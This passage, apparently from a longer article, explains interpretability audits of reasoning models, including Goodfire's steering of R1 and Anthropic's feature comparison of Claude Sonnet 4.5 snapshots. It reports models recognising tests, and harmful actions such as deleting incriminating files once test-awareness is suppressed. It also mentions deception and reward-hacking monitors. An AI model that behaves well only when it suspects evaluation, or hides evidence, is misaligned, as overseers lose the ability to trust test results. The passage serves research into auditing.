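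Goodfire's SAEs for R1 contain features for behaviors such as backtracking. Goodfire doesn't compare R1 with its base model, so the results can't show whether post-training created or strengthened these features.

In Goodfire's early experiments, steering R1 from the start of its reasoning failed. Steering worked only after the model had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats this opening almost as part of the prompt. An auditor who steered only the first few tokens could wrongly conclude that a feature has no effect.

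Steering with a feature labeled "Answer Quickly" shortened R1's reasoning at strengths of 5 to 7, but at higher strengths the model unexpectedly returned to its normal behavior before eventually becoming incoherent. Goodfire suggests the model may detect the disruption and correct for it. Simpler explanations are possible, and the company says it hadn't yet systematically investigated how often these effects occur or what causes them.

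"Answer Quickly" would be an obvious feature to use in an audit for padding, but Goodfire's published example uses a question about the meaning of life, which has no correct answer. To test whether the reasoning lost to steering was padding, an audit would need problems with known answers and, for comparison, random features steered at the same strengths.

### Why Claude behaved better on tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model in 2025, includes an audit of features across post-training. The audit concerns safety tests, not reasoning, but it addresses the similar question of whether the model's results improved for the intended reason.

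Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training and checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. It then compared each feature's average activation over tokens in an early snapshot and in the final model. The prompts included "honeypots", invented scenarios that give the model an apparent opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself.

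The feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" rose most on the honeypots. Features for machine-generated text, fictional content, and AI safety discussions were also among the ten that rose most on some of the misalignment tests. Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts in the honeypot set, so the rise couldn't come from the model writing that it was being tested.

The rankings also included many features with no obvious connection to the question. A feature for word fragments ranked third on the honeypots, and one for colons in structured data ranked sixth. On ordinary chat questions, the features with the largest increases mostly concerned conversation formatting. Anthropic's staff labelled the features of interest by hand, and a language model labelled most of the others.

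The feature labeled "fake or suspicious content" could respond to the fraud in a story as well as to signs that the story is invented, because it makes words such as "fraud" more likely and some test scenarios describe fraud. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so the rise may be smaller on unfamiliar tests.

Anthropic steered the model away from 14 directions to find out whether recognizing a test affected its behavior. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and another a real one. The table shows how often the model took harmful actions.

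| Test | Model said it was a test, unsteered | Harmful actions, unsteered | Highest rate after steering | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not stated |

Steering with ten random SAE features of the same size produced no harmful actions on the honeypots, so it is unlikely that any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. The control is less informative for the directions from contrasting prompts, because Anthropic didn't match their size to the SAE features'. In one case, a steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

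Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted behavior without steering. It sampled ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot, which still misbehaved occasionally. Among responses that didn't mention a test, four of the features together distinguished good from bad behavior only slightly better than chance. Recognizing the test seems to account for some of the improvement, but the features explain little of the variation between responses. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion and notes that the steered final model still did at least as well as earlier Claude models.

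A simpler method, which needs no SAE, supported part of this finding. It exaggerates the difference between an old model and a new one when choosing each token:

amplified score = new score + α (new score − old score)

If a word's score rose from 2.0 to 3.0, amplification at α = 1 raises it to 4.0. Statements that the model was being tested appeared more often in the amplified model's output, and often earlier. An auditor could use the same method on a reasoning model to check whether amplifying the difference mostly adds hesitation.

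Anthropic did not look for filler in the audit, but on a test of sycophancy, the feature with the seventh-largest increase was labelled "discourse structure and reasoning function words". The automated system generated that label, and Anthropic doesn't report steering the feature. The increase could reflect clearer explanations or just wordier ones, and an audit of length would have to determine which.

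According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model's behavior, couldn't rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to the model recognising tests. This agrees with Anthropic's finding but isn't an independent check of the features.

### Feature analyses in later system cards

Anthropic continued to use such methods in 2026, experimenting with SAE features and activation oracles when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 (*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*). Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

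The company reportedly used SAE features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of that model's card, describes an automated system that sampled responses during post-training and used features for concepts such as reward hacking and deception. Another page of the same summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists features labelled "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Such monitoring could show when a problem began, which comparing two snapshots can't do.

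Models' ability to recognize tests has remained a concern. *I Read All 232 Pages of the Opus 4.7 System Card* quotes a review that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview write. According to the review, suppressing Opus 4.7's representations of being tested increased deceptive behavior more than it did in recent earlier models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behavior so far.

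A review of one Claude model by another is only partly independent. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, an outside critique of a later card, argues that when most of the evaluators come from the same model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies when a related model labels features and then judges whether steering had the expected effect.

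### Why outsiders can seldom repeat these audits

A company that sells access to a model normally returns only text, sometimes with token probabilities. An auditor needs the model's activations to measure features, and has to change those activations while the model runs to steer or ablate features. Both usually require the weights. Measuring what post-training changed also requires an earlier checkpoint, which even developers of open models often keep private.

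| Audit | What an outsider would need | Possible for outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues' predictions for Dolci | Dataset, open model, an SAE | Yes |
| Their test of the predictions | The same, plus computing power for DPO | Yes, at some cost |
| Deng and colleagues' repetition features | Open weights and released SAEs | Yes |
| Deng and colleagues' training comparison | Starting models, training data and settings | Only approximately |
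| Goodfire's steering of R1 | Open weights and hardware for a very large model | For a few groups |
| Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 4.5 snapshots | Private weights, snapshots and SAE | No |

Outsiders without access to a closed model's internals can use the text-based methods that Kempf and colleagues tested to compare its responses with another model's, but these methods can't show which internal features caused a difference.

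Access also determines who makes the choices that affect a result. Anthropic chose the prompts, wrote the most important labels and adjusted the steering strengths case by case. It had good reason to adjust the strengths, since steering that is too weak has no effect and steering that is too strong produces nonsense. But outsiders can't check whether other reasonable choices would have led to a different conclusion.

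A developer could allow a partial check without releasing the weights. Outside auditors could choose new prompts and specify the random controls. The developer could then run the experiments on both snapshots and return the feature activations and steered responses. For an audit of response length, the auditors would also need each response's token count and whether its answer was correct. They would still have to trust the developer to run the experiments as agreed.
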